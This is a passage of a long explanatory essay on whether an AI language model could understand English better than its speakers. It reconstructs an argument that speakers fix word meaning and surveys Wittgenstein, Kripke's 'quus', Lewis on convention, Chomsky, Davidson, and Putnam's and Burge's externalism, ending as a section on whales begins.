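# Can an AI system understand a human language better than its speakers?

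## The question and the argument in outline

Large language models, computer systems that reply to text with text, now use English well enough that people dispute whether they understand it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, thinks they do. Dwivedi (2025), in *Veena Dwivedi discusses limits to AI's ability to understand*, quotes him as still amazed that "they really do understand what they're saying", and argues against him from her own research on how humans process language. Even those who agree with Hinton can ask whether a system could come to understand a human language better than the people who speak it. According to one argument, it could not, because speakers give their words their meanings, so no outsider, however clever, could show that all the speakers are wrong about those meanings. It is then easy to draw the more comforting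 conclusion that a machine that can never surpass humans in language can never gain the upper hand over them.

Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Bachelor* (1913) gives the word's first sense as "a man of any age who has not been married". This excludes divorced and widowed men, as WordUp's *bachelor*, a present-day entry for learners, states explicitly. Suppose an AI system's output includes the claim that every English speaker is wrong about this, and that the word actually covers widowers. What could make that claim true, if it is about what "bachelor" already means and not a proposal to change how people talk?

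An older use of "bachelor" could not make the word apply to widowers today. The 1913 entry also records that Ben Jonson used "bachelor" of an unmarried woman, but it marks that sense obsolete. A forgotten sense that included widowers would likewise show only what the word used to mean. A discovery about widowers would not help, since everyone already knows the relevant fact, that they married and their spouses died. Power would not help either. The English philosopher John Locke, in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding, Book 3*, recalls that the emperor Augustus, who ruled the world, admitted he could not make a new Latin word.

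The remaining evidence is the record of how people talk. A system that had read far more English than any person could might find that speakers regularly call widowers bachelors and accept it when others do, whatever definition dictionaries give. This would be evidence that people had been applying the word correctly all along, so it would be odd to conclude from it that they were all wrong.

### Terms, and how a language model learns

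A speech community is the people who share a language and hold one another to its norms, such as the English speakers who would correct a child for calling a widowed grandfather a bachelor. Their usage is the whole pattern of how they apply, explain and correct their words, as distinct from one speaker's habits. Word meaning is what an expression means in the language, whoever uses it. "Bachelor" means a man who has never married, even when the speaker thinks it means a man who lives alone. Speaker meaning is what a person intends to convey by an utterance on one occasion. A woman who looks at a week of dirty dishes and says "I married a bachelor" conveys that her husband keeps house like a single man, but the meaning of the word hasn't changed. The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of. Hard cases such as the Pope aside, the extension of "bachelor" contains the men who have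 never married and no widowers. The system's announcement is a claim about word meaning and extension, not about what anyone intends on a particular occasion.

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It is first trained on text, most of it written by humans, which software cuts into short pieces called tokens. Given a run of tokens, the network returns a probability for each token that might come next. If the text runs "he never married and died a" and the next word is "bachelor", the training procedure checks how much probability the network gave to that word and adjusts the weights so that it would give slightly more next time. (Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token.) After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights encode what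 Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, describe as a model of how symbols combine and replace one another, learned from samples of language use. Developers then tune the network on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks, until it answers questions and carries out work instead of just continuing the text. Many models also learn from images and sound, but almost all the evidence such a model has about "bachelor" is how English speakers have used the word.

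### Four ways to understand a language better

People can mean different things by understanding a language, and Sahlgren and Carlsson think that much of the disagreement over machines comes from treating understanding as one thing. Their example is the word "door". Someone who uses the word correctly in sentences may or may not be able to point to a door. And if a person with full arms looks at you and calls out "door!", you have missed the request if you reply "yes, it is", even though you know what the word means.

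A comparison between an AI system and human speakers needs to distinguish at least four senses of "better". The first is accuracy about what words mean in the language. The announcement about "bachelor" is a claim to be more accurate than everyone else. The second is interpretation, or grasping what a speaker intends. A better interpreter more reliably recognizes the request in "door!" or the sarcasm in an email. The third is knowledge about the language, including its history, its grammar and the frequency of its words. The 1913 entry traces "bachelor" to a Late Latin word for the tenant of a certain kind of farm, and millions of people use the word correctly without knowing this. The fourth is effectiveness in using words to get things done, such as winning an argument, calming a crowd or drafting an enforceable contract.

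People often have some of these abilities without the others. A swindler may be extremely effective with a small vocabulary and almost no grammar, and a learned etymologist may be a poor listener. The same could be true of machines. The argument that follows concerns only accuracy about meaning, so a system might outdo every human at interpretation, knowledge and effectiveness without affecting the conclusion. The argument also does not depend on the more radical view that a machine's words mean nothing at all, which *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends on the ground that models lack the right kinds of intentions.

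### The argument in steps

The argument appears to have no standard published version, so the numbered one here is reconstructed from parts found separately in the philosophy of language and in writing about the dangers of AI.

1. The practice of its speakers fixes what the expressions of a language mean.
2. Those whose practice fixes the meanings cannot, as a body, be mistaken about them.
3. A system understands the language better than its speakers do only if it is right about some meaning where the speakers, as a body, are mistaken.
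4. So no system understands the language better than its speakers do.

A further claim carries the argument from language to power:

5. A system that cannot surpass humans in language cannot dominate them.

Step 1 is an old idea, though its modern defenders cite Ludwig Wittgenstein more often than anyone earlier. Locke held that the sounds of a language have no natural tie to what they stand for. In his view, common use attaches them to particular ideas "by a tacit consent", and someone who applies a word to a different idea does not speak properly. The American philosopher David Lewis made the idea more exact. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his proposal that a population uses a language when it maintains a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. People are truthful in a language if they try never to utter a sentence that is false in it, and they are trusting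 if, roughly, they expect the same of others.

The philosopher John Hawthorne raised a difficulty about how far such a convention reaches, and Lewis restated it in *Meaning Without Use* in order to answer it. People never utter most of the sentences that English allows, so they never utter them falsely. Two languages could therefore agree on every sentence people do or might use but give the rest different truth conditions, and English speakers would be truthful and trusting in both. If practice is to fix the meaning of the whole language, it must somehow pick out one of the two, and a convention about uttered sentences does not pick one out on its own.

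The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the reasoning for that step is roughly as follows. To be mistaken is to fall short of some standard. By step 1, the standard for what "bachelor" means is the practice of English speakers, and a practice cannot fall short of itself. One speaker, or a thousand, can depart from what the rest do, but all of them together have nothing to depart from. By step 3, a system could understand the language better than its speakers only if there were a collective error, meaning a mistake about a word's meaning or extension that the whole speech community shares, and the system got the same point right.

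The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Steps 1 and 2 together imply that the speakers of a language, as a group, are not mistaken about any of its meanings. According to step 3, a system can understand the language better than they do only if they are mistaken about some meaning. It follows that no system understands the language better, so anyone who denies step 4 must reject at least one of the first three steps. The stronger conclusion that no system ever *could* understand the language better requires reading all three premises as true at all times, whatever machines people build.

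Steps 1 to 4 do not depend on what the system is made of. Replacing "system" with "linguist" or "visitor from another planet" would not change the reasoning.

Step 5 is a separate premise. Here, "dominate" means to have the power to impose outcomes on humans that they cannot resist or reverse. Steps 4 and 5 together imply that no system can dominate humans, as long as "surpass in language" in step 5 means the same as "understand better" in step 3, namely being more accurate about meaning.

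Other writers offer similar reassurance for different reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Intelligence, they say, is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and no one can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. According to Simon's (2023) review of the book, they conclude that machines will not master human language either. Simon is not persuaded. He points out that although nobody may be able to predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will make landfall, people do build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, he argues, an intelligent machine would only have to be a system of the right general type, not a copy of anyone's brain. The Wolfram Institute's essay *Human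 Language and Machine Language* argues that human language is an animal's language, bound up with an animal's needs and motives. On this view, a computer wants nothing and so "will not suddenly decide to kill us", although people may still use it to kill or cause a disaster by mistake.

In both of these, the machine lacks either the capacity for intelligence or a motive. Steps 1 to 4 do not depend on any defect in the machine. They would apply even to a system with a flawless command of English because, by step 2, the speakers share no error for it to correct.

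### Where the steps may slip

One danger is confusing a single speaker with the speakers as a body. Single speakers plainly make mistakes about words. Locke describes a child who has noticed only the bright yellow colour of gold, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Every English speaker could be like this child about some word, one about "bachelor" and another about "gold", without there being any word that every speaker gets wrong. The speakers as a body would then be in error about nothing, and step 4 would stand, yet a system free of all these errors would be more accurate than any person alive. Step 4 therefore does not imply that no system could understand English better than *you* do. The choice of comparison also matters outside the philosophy of language. University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* objects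 to measuring AI against one individual, on the ground that human intelligence rests on a collective capacity.

The slide can also start from people's authority over their own intentions, if we assume that a community has the same authority over what its words mean. Locke gives every man the liberty to make words stand for whatever ideas he pleases, and he has a point about speaker meaning, since the woman with the dirty dishes is well placed to tell us what she meant. But a few hundred million people do not have a single intention to consult, so any collective authority they have over word meaning needs a separate argument.

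The other danger is confusing fixing a meaning with knowing it. Buyers and sellers fix the average price of wheat, but a statistician may learn it before they do. Step 1 is about fixing meaning, and whether step 2 follows from it depends on what counts as a mistake by a whole body of speakers. If it means that their practice as a whole fails to fit the meaning, step 1 nearly rules this out. If it means that they share a false belief about the meaning, for instance in the explanations they would all give when asked, step 1 does not obviously rule it out, and step 2 needs further support. The imagined record in which people explain "bachelor" as "never married" but go on calling widowers bachelors would be a mistake of belief without a mistake of practice.

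American courts have met a practical version of this gap. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* the parties disputed whether an in-ground trampoline, with its retaining wall and decorative wooden cap, counted as "landscaping" in the word's common sense under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom, a competent English speaker whose own usage helps fix what the word means, found the question hard. JD Supra's *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?* recounts that dictionary definitions did not help him and that, on a whim, he had a law clerk put a question to ChatGPT. His separate opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), very cautiously proposes that judges looking for the ordinary meaning of legal texts consider whether language models might inform the search. Lawyers have not settled the matter, and Colorado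 Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) is still examining whether courts may use the models in this way. A judge who did so would be using the model to find out what English speakers already mean by a word, not to overrule them, because his own knowledge of English had not given him the answer.

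## Why meaning is held to depend on human usage

Step 1 is the claim that speakers' practice fixes what their words mean. Almost nobody disputes a weak version of it. If English speakers had always called a kind of duck a "bachelor", the word would have meant that kind of duck. But the argument also has to rule out the possibility that "bachelor" gets its meaning from something other than practice, such as an idea in the speaker's mind or a rule that exists whether or not anyone follows it. Otherwise a system might consult that idea or rule and find that everyone had got the word wrong.

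The best-known case for the stronger claim is in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He wrote the book as numbered remarks, many of them questions or short imagined scenes, and never set the argument out in order. Readers still disagree about what the argument is.

### Use, rules and private languages

In the opening remark of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, someone takes a slip marked "five red apples" to a shopkeeper, who opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a chart of colour samples and counts out five apples of that colour. To fill the order, the shopkeeper only has to know what to do with the word "five". He doesn't first have to find an idea that it stands for, though there ought to be one if Locke was right that words stand for ideas. Wittgenstein generalises in §43 that in a large class of cases, though not all,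 the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

A list of past uses would not be enough, because speakers keep applying words to things they have never met. A natural explanation is that they have learned a rule that already determines the right answer in each new case. Wittgenstein tests this idea in §§185–202 with a pupil whose teacher tells him to write a number series by adding 2 each time. He does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

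The teacher cannot refute the pupil with her earlier examples, which fit his series as well as hers. She could explain the rule in more words, but he may take those in an unexpected way too. If every rule needs an interpretation, and some interpretation will make any answer fit, then nothing the pupil writes could either follow the rule or break it. Wittgenstein states this paradox in §201 and, in the same remark, attributes it to a misunderstanding. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule or going against it. A walker usually follows a signpost without interpreting it, because she has learned to go where it points, and signposts can direct her only because people regularly use them that way. Following a rule is in this sense a custom or practice, and you can believe that you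 are following a rule when you are not.

From §243 onwards, Wittgenstein considers a language that only one person could ever understand, because its words refer to sensations that nobody else can know. (The last speaker of a dying language does not have a private language in this sense, since others could still learn it.) In §258 a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, having given "S" its meaning just by concentrating on the sensation the first time. When he writes "S" again the next day, his only check on whether he is using it correctly is his impression that the sensation is the same. Whatever seems right to him will therefore be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here at all. A better memory would not help, because the man has set no standard for his memory to preserve. In §265 Wittgenstein compares checking one impression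 against another to buying a second copy of the morning paper to confirm a story in the first.

Agreement among speakers fixes what they are claiming, and the facts settle whether the claim is true. In §241 an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true, and Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. In §242 he compares language with measurement. If people who measured the same table kept getting wildly different lengths, there would be no such activity as measuring. They have to agree in most of their results, as well as on the definition of a metre, but their agreement does not make the table two metres long. Similarly, English speakers who never agreed about which men were bachelors would have no common word "bachelor". Yet a man who secretly married in his youth is not a bachelor, whatever his neighbours say about him.

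### Kripke's "quus"

Much of the later debate concerns a more radical version of the puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" and suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of many of his formulations.

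Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, restates the example. Suppose that you have so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", written here as ⊕:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

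*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same result for every pair of numbers you have added, so your past answers do not show which you meant.

The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild, and asks only what makes it false. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and that you remember your past correctly. As Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, the sceptic also lets you use every fact about your past behaviour, mind and body, including facts that no real person could discover. If none of these facts makes it true that you meant plus, then there was no fact about which function you meant, rather than a fact you lack the evidence to establish.

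Kripke considers many facts that might settle whether you meant plus or quus, and rejects them all. You may have learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "plus". A mental image, or a special feeling that comes with the word, would need interpreting too. Plus is a simpler function than quus, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports the reply that you do not work out what you mean by "plus" by looking for the simplest explanation of your past behaviour, as you might with a stranger.

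A more promising candidate is your disposition to answer, meaning what you would say if asked for a given sum. You would say 125 here, not 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three problems for this proposal. First, some numbers are so large that you would die before taking them in, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits all your dispositions. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be correct. Third, dispositions concern what you *will* say, whereas what you mean by "plus" bears on what you *should* say.

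Another reply is that meaning plus is a basic state of mind, which nothing else explains. Kripke calls this desperate, because he finds it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that already covers infinitely many sums. The British philosopher Crispin Wright finds it less mysterious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. The intention covers countless possible trespassers, none of whom he has thought about, and nobody finds that strange. If Wright is right, the sceptic loses, but the reply so far doesn't involve a community, so what each speaker means could depend only on that speaker's own mind.

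If no answer works, it seems to follow that nobody has ever meant anything by any word, since the same reasoning applies to every word. Kripke calls this conclusion "incredible and self-defeating", because the words that state it would be meaningless too.

### The appeal to the community

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the speaker. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, and why saying so is useful. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers look like slips, unlike the answer 5. Saying this is useful because, for example, it helps shoppers tell which grocers will count out five apples as they would.

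If a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth confidently calls a blue thing "green", nobody is there to correct him. Kripke argues that as long as we consider him by himself, we have no grounds for saying he should have answered differently. In a community, others may disagree with him, and his confidence no longer settles whether he is right. Kripke therefore concludes that the practice of saying what people mean depends on their belonging to a community.

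Step 1 is about what fixes meaning, and on Kripke's account no fact does, so his argument does not prove step 1. The agreement of other speakers entitles them to say that Jones means plus, but it does not make that statement true. A defender of step 1 needs a bolder theory, such as that of Paul Horwich, a British philosopher who appeals to the dispositions of the whole community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people mean by a word whatever it means in their community.

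Many readers think that Kripke misread Wittgenstein. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker object that Wittgenstein thought philosophical scepticism nonsensical all his life, so he is unlikely to have built his main work on a sceptical problem. They and Colin McGinn also argue that a practice requires many occasions, not many people, so Crusoe could have one. John McDowell agrees that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, but he thinks the practice has to be communal, because people learn to follow a signpost by being brought into a custom. This dispute has limited bearing on step 1, because English has many speakers, and even if Crusoe could have a language of his own, it would not follow that one person's habits could settle what English words mean.

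A community may also be no better placed than Crusoe to answer the sceptic. Blackburn (1984) defends the individual on this point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, the combined dispositions of a community's members are still finite, so some function like quus fits them as well as plus does. And if Crusoe has no standard because whatever seems right to him is right, a community in the same position would appear to have none either. Wright (1984) holds that a "thinner" notion of correctness can survive, but that if we want fully objective meanings, the community fares no better than the would-be speaker of a private language.

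Boghossian doubts that we need to mention the community even to say when people are entitled to talk of meaning. We could say that Jones means plus as long as he has answered most sums correctly so far, a condition that mentions only Jones. Someone who knew she had been drinking would not require Jones to agree with her before crediting him with being able to add. She cares whether he answers correctly, and her own answers help her judge that only when she is reliable. Even if English speakers did always compare Jones with the community, this would tell us only about English, not about every possible language.

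Boghossian's other objection bears directly on step 1. On a dark enough night, you might call a cow a horse because it looked like one. If you would make this mistake, so would 17,000 people with eyesight like yours. But if the community's dispositions fix what "horse" means, the word must apply to these cows as well as to horses, and nobody has made a mistake.

Asking more people helps only if their errors are independent. If three people are each right four times in five and err independently, the majority is right about nine times in ten (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The majority of a very large group would almost never be wrong. But people who look at the same cow on the same dark night do not make independent errors.

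A defender of step 1 can reply that calling things horses is only part of the practice. People also go back in daylight, see the cow and withdraw what they said, and the meaning of "horse" has to fit these corrections as well as what they first said. This seems right, but it raises the question of which parts of the practice count. Boghossian demands an answer that does not already rely on the notion of meaning, because he is testing theories that try to explain meaning in more basic terms. Step 1 does not have to meet that demand. Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, thinks that people follow rules because they have been trained in a practice, and that we cannot describe the training or the practice without already talking about meaning. Step 1 can survive in this form, but it is then less informative, because it gives no method for deriving the meanings of words from a bare record of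 sounds and movements.

### Lewis on convention

David Lewis reached a version of step 1 by a different route. MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) presents his view as a way of combining two ideas about what a language is. On one, it is a formal object that pairs sentences with meanings. On the other, it is a rational activity that people carry on with words. There are countless ways of pairing sentences with meanings, and most of them are languages that nobody speaks. Lewis thought that a population speaks one of them when it has the convention of truthfulness and trust described earlier. To see how meaning then depends on mutual expectation, we need his account of what a convention is. Taking the conditions given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and MIT OpenCourseWare together, a regularity in what people do or believe is a convention in a population if:

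1. Everyone conforms to it (Lewis allowed a few exceptions).
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. This belief gives everyone a good reason to conform.
4. People generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but one.
5. Some other regularity could have served instead.
6. All of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

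Driving on the right meets all six conditions. Drivers keep to the right mainly because others do, and the left would have worked just as well. In a nuclear standoff, each side also arms because it expects the other to. But each would be glad if the other stopped, so condition 4 fails.

Suppose Ann tells Ben that her uncle is a bachelor. She says it because she believes her uncle has never married and expects Ben to understand it that way. Ben believes her because he expects her to use the sentence only if she believes her uncle has never married. If English speakers all came to expect "bachelor" to cover widowers too, each of them would have a reason to use and understand it in the new way, and its meaning would have changed. No single speaker, however powerful, could bring about this change alone.

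Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's earlier book, *Convention*, required only truthfulness from speakers, not trust from hearers, and wonders whether Lewis had good reasons for adding trust. One reason is that Ann has little to gain from being truthful in English unless Ben trusts her to be. Other people's conversations matter to her mainly because they have shaped what Ben expects.

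Jackman, in *Convention and Language*, raises a more serious difficulty. Lewis explains a shared language by its speakers' beliefs and expectations, so these must have their content independently of the language. Jackman calls such speakers "conceptually autonomous" and argues that this autonomy conflicts with how we describe people's beliefs when we assume that they share a language. For example, a child may think that any man who lives alone is a bachelor. When she says that her uncle is a bachelor, we report that she believes he is a bachelor, just as her parents do, although her notion of a bachelor differs from theirs. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge drew far-reaching conclusions from similar cases. Jackman would keep the view that language has conventions but change Lewis's definition of a convention.

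The quus puzzle is closely related to Hawthorne's difficulty about the sentences that nobody utters, since in both cases two meanings agree on everything people have said and differ elsewhere. Lewis thought that facts about the world help determine which one is meant. In a 1983 article he argued that adding is more natural than "quadding", which is "worse by a disjunction", so someone who means to go on in the same way means to add. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, a word has the most natural of the meanings that fit its use. Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties such as being green and mathematical functions such as plus. But if Lewis was right, step 1 needs amending, because practice would fix meaning only together with facts about which things are really alike, and speakers don't determine those facts.

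### Grice, Chomsky and Davidson

Paul Grice, a British philosopher, started from speaker meaning. His article "Meaning" (1957) compares two ways of informing a man that his wife is too familiar with someone else: showing him a photograph of the pair and drawing him a picture of them. He would learn this from the photograph even if he came across it by accident, but he learns it from the drawing only if he realizes that the artist is trying to tell him something. Grice concluded that, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to have an effect on her hearer, intends him to recognize this intention, and intends his recognition to be part of why it has the effect.

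Grice starts from speakers' intentions and uses them to explain word meaning. In later work he held that a word has a meaning in a group when its members have a settled procedure of using it to get a certain thing across, and keep to the procedure partly because others have it too. Step 1 therefore still holds, but Grice explains it further. English speakers' use of "bachelor" fixes its meaning because of what they intend when they use it. Starting from intentions does not answer Kripke's sceptic, however. Boghossian argues that the puzzle applies to thoughts as much as to words, so we can also ask what makes your intention to add an intention to add and not to quadd.

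The American linguist Noam Chomsky rejects step 1 as it stands, because he doubts that there is any well-defined thing called English for a practice to fix. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), he points out that people call Dutch and German two languages, although some German dialects are very close to Dutch ones and their speakers cannot understand certain other German dialects. Politics and history have drawn these boundaries. He thinks a scientist can instead study the system of rules in one person's mind, which he calls an I-language ("I" for "internal" and "individual"). This system develops in a child largely under the direction of human biology. Chomsky also disputes Kripke's reliance on agreement. A small child who says "sleeped" disagrees with the adults around her, yet we readily say that she is following a rule for the past tense.

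The example is more convincing about grammar than about vocabulary. A child's own mind may well determine how she forms the past tense. But if she calls every man who lives alone a bachelor, she will usually accept correction, which suggests that she was trying to use the word as other people do. One version of step 1 does survive in Chomsky's picture, in which the state of each speaker's mind determines what her words mean for her. But it is of little use to the rest of the argument, because without a common language, no group of speakers sets the standard. We can no longer ask whether a system understands English better than English speakers do, only whether it understands a particular speaker's language better than that speaker does.

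Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, went further in "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986). The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who uses these words when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. People can understand her even though no convention gives "epitaph" the meaning of "epithet". Davidson's explanation is that a hearer begins with a *prior theory*, his expectations about what the speaker's words will mean. As she talks, he adjusts it to fit what she is saying, and the result is his *passing theory*. To communicate, they need to share only the passing theory, which the hearer may invent on the spot and never use again. Since neither of them learned it in advance, it is not a convention. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be, a definite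 structure that speakers learn and then apply.

People still can't mean whatever they like, because a speaker has to intend something she can expect her hearer to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Verheggen's distinction between communitarians and interpersonalists. Communitarians think that to have a first language, you must mean by your words what the members of some community mean by them. Interpersonalists, including Davidson, think only that you must have used at least some of your words to communicate with other people. Davidson therefore accepts the part of step 1 that says meaning depends on interaction between speakers, but not the part that says it depends on a single shared practice.

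It is hard to do without that second part. Mrs Malaprop is funny because "epitaph" already means an inscription on a tomb. The audience understands her but also hears that she has used the wrong word, and her intention does not make it the right one. Davidson could reply that her word has a literal meaning on that occasion, the one in the passing theory, and that calling it wrong only means that she did not talk as others do. But this reply gives the defender of step 1 most of what he wants. By "the practice" he means how others talk, and that is a standard she can fail to meet even when everyone understands her.

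### What step 1 leaves open

Lewis's sixth condition requires speakers to have common knowledge of their convention, but fixing a meaning still differs from knowing it, because the knowledge he requires is very limited. Speakers may be unable to put it into words, and they need it only about particular cases as these come up, not about the language as a whole. Wittgenstein similarly equates understanding a language with mastering a technique (§199), and people can master a technique without being able to describe it. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. In the same way, the speakers who fix the meaning of "bachelor" must be able to use the word but need not be able to explain it.

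Step 1 also doesn't require the speakers to be human. Lewis's conditions concern a population whose members have beliefs, preferences and reasons, and Martians might meet them. Wittgenstein writes of human beings and their form of life in §241, and his followers disagree about whether a language model could share enough of that life to take part. But excluding the model on those grounds requires a further view about who can be a speaker. If a machine became a speaker, so that people adopted its uses of words and accepted its corrections as they do each other's, its practice would count along with theirs under step 1.

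## Whether a whole community can be mistaken about its own words

"Bachelor" is an easy case for step 2, the claim that a whole community of speakers cannot be mistaken about what its words mean. To apply the word, speakers only need to know whether a man has ever married, and somebody usually knows. "Water" and "gold" are harder cases because what they apply to seems to depend on what the substance is made of, which no speaker of any language knew for most of history.

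### Twin Earth

Putnam built an argument on this dependence in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well, but instead of H₂O it has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

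In 1750, nobody on either planet had the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings about what each called "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word was nevertheless true only of H₂O, and his double's only of XYZ, just as the two words are today. Since nothing in their minds accounts for the difference, something outside them must. The view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings or community is called externalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now", but many linguists who follow Chomsky are not externalists.

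The argument relies on a view of how people explain a word like "water". Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" assumes that it holds the liquid she and other speakers usually call water, and not gin. If it does, her explanation comes to this:

*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff we actually call "water"

Speakers supply the samples of water, but the nature of those samples determines what else counts as water, and it may take a lot of science to find out. Suppose a traveller had brought a bottle of XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, to London in 1750. Everyone there would have wrongly called it water.

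Putnam makes the same point about gold. Suppose a lump of metal passed every test for gold that the ancient Greeks had, but a modern chemist could easily show it to be something else. Archimedes would have called it gold, and he would have been mistaken. Putnam says we can judge this because we have the better theory, and he thinks we could have persuaded Archimedes too. If we had melted the lump in front of him, it might have separated into two metals, which would have made him doubt that it was gold, and a lesson in chemistry would then have convinced him. If he had replied that anything with the right look and weight was gold, however it behaved, then his word, unlike ours, would have applied to the lump. Putnam concedes that nobody can be certain how the ancient Greek word worked, but he sees no serious doubt about the English one.

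This kind of error has a limit. The people of 1750 could all be wrong about the traveller's bottle, but not about most of what they called water, because those lakes and rivers set the standard for what counts as water.

A defender of step 2 can also reply that Archimedes was mistaken about the lump, not about the word. He knew what "gold" meant, just as you know what "horse" means when you mistake a cow for one in the dark. This reply is reasonable, but it restricts step 2 to what words mean and leaves out what they are true of, so step 3 needs the same restriction for the argument to remain valid. The conclusion would then be only that, even if a system knew better than all English speakers which things are gold, it would not thereby understand English better. Putnam would reject even this conclusion, since he counts a difference in what "gold" is true of as a difference in its meaning.

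### Elms, arthritis and sofas

Many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" cannot tell one tree from the other. Putnam admits that he was one of them, and that his idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech. When he said "elm", the word still referred only to elms, because he relied on speakers who knew the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. For example, some people wear gold rings, others sell them and others test the metal, and the wearers can talk about gold without learning the test. Putnam compares such a word to a steamship, which needs a crew, and says philosophers had tended to think of all words as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone.

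These examples clearly don't refute step 2, because the community as a whole can tell elms from beeches even though the average speaker can't. Water in 1750 was different because no chemist anywhere could have told speakers what it was made of.

In *Individualism and the Mental*, Burge argues that a person's thoughts, like the meanings of their words, depend on other people. He describes a man who has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it stiffens his fingers. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There he tells his doctor the same thing and may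 well be right. Segal calls the two patients Alf and Twin Alf, and restates the conclusion as the claim that only Alf believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Twin Alf has no concept of arthritis, because the experts around him use the word to mean something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls his general thesis anti-individualism, the view that the nature of most mental states that represent something depends on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics.

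Alf is mistaken only because the rest of the community uses the word differently. So far this favours step 2, since it gives the community authority even over what its members are thinking. But Burge later argued, in "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), that the whole community can be wrong too.

His example there is a man who has learned the word "sofa" in the normal way and knows that everyone explains it as a piece of furniture for sitting on. He comes to suspect that they are all mistaken, and that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, most of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. A few experiments would show that he is wrong. But other people can understand his doubt and answer it with evidence, without having to conclude that he is using "sofa" in some private sense.

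Burge traces this to how people arrive at explanations of words. Competent speakers consider clear examples, propose a description that fits them, and revise it when somebody points out a feature they have missed. The description they agree on is about what the examples are like, and it can be false. If the doubter had been right, "sofa" would still have applied to the same objects, but everyone would have been explaining it wrongly. Speakers would have had a false belief about the word while using it correctly. If step 2 covers what speakers believe about their words, it has to rule out this kind of mistake.

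The argument works less well for "bachelor". Someone might suspect that all the men we call bachelors have secretly married. If he were right, we would say that none of them was a bachelor, whereas sofas would still be sofas if the doubter were right that they are works of art.

### When the whale stopped being a fish

The cases of Archimedes and the man with the sofa are imaginary, but in 1818 a New York jury had to decide a real one about the meaning of a common word.

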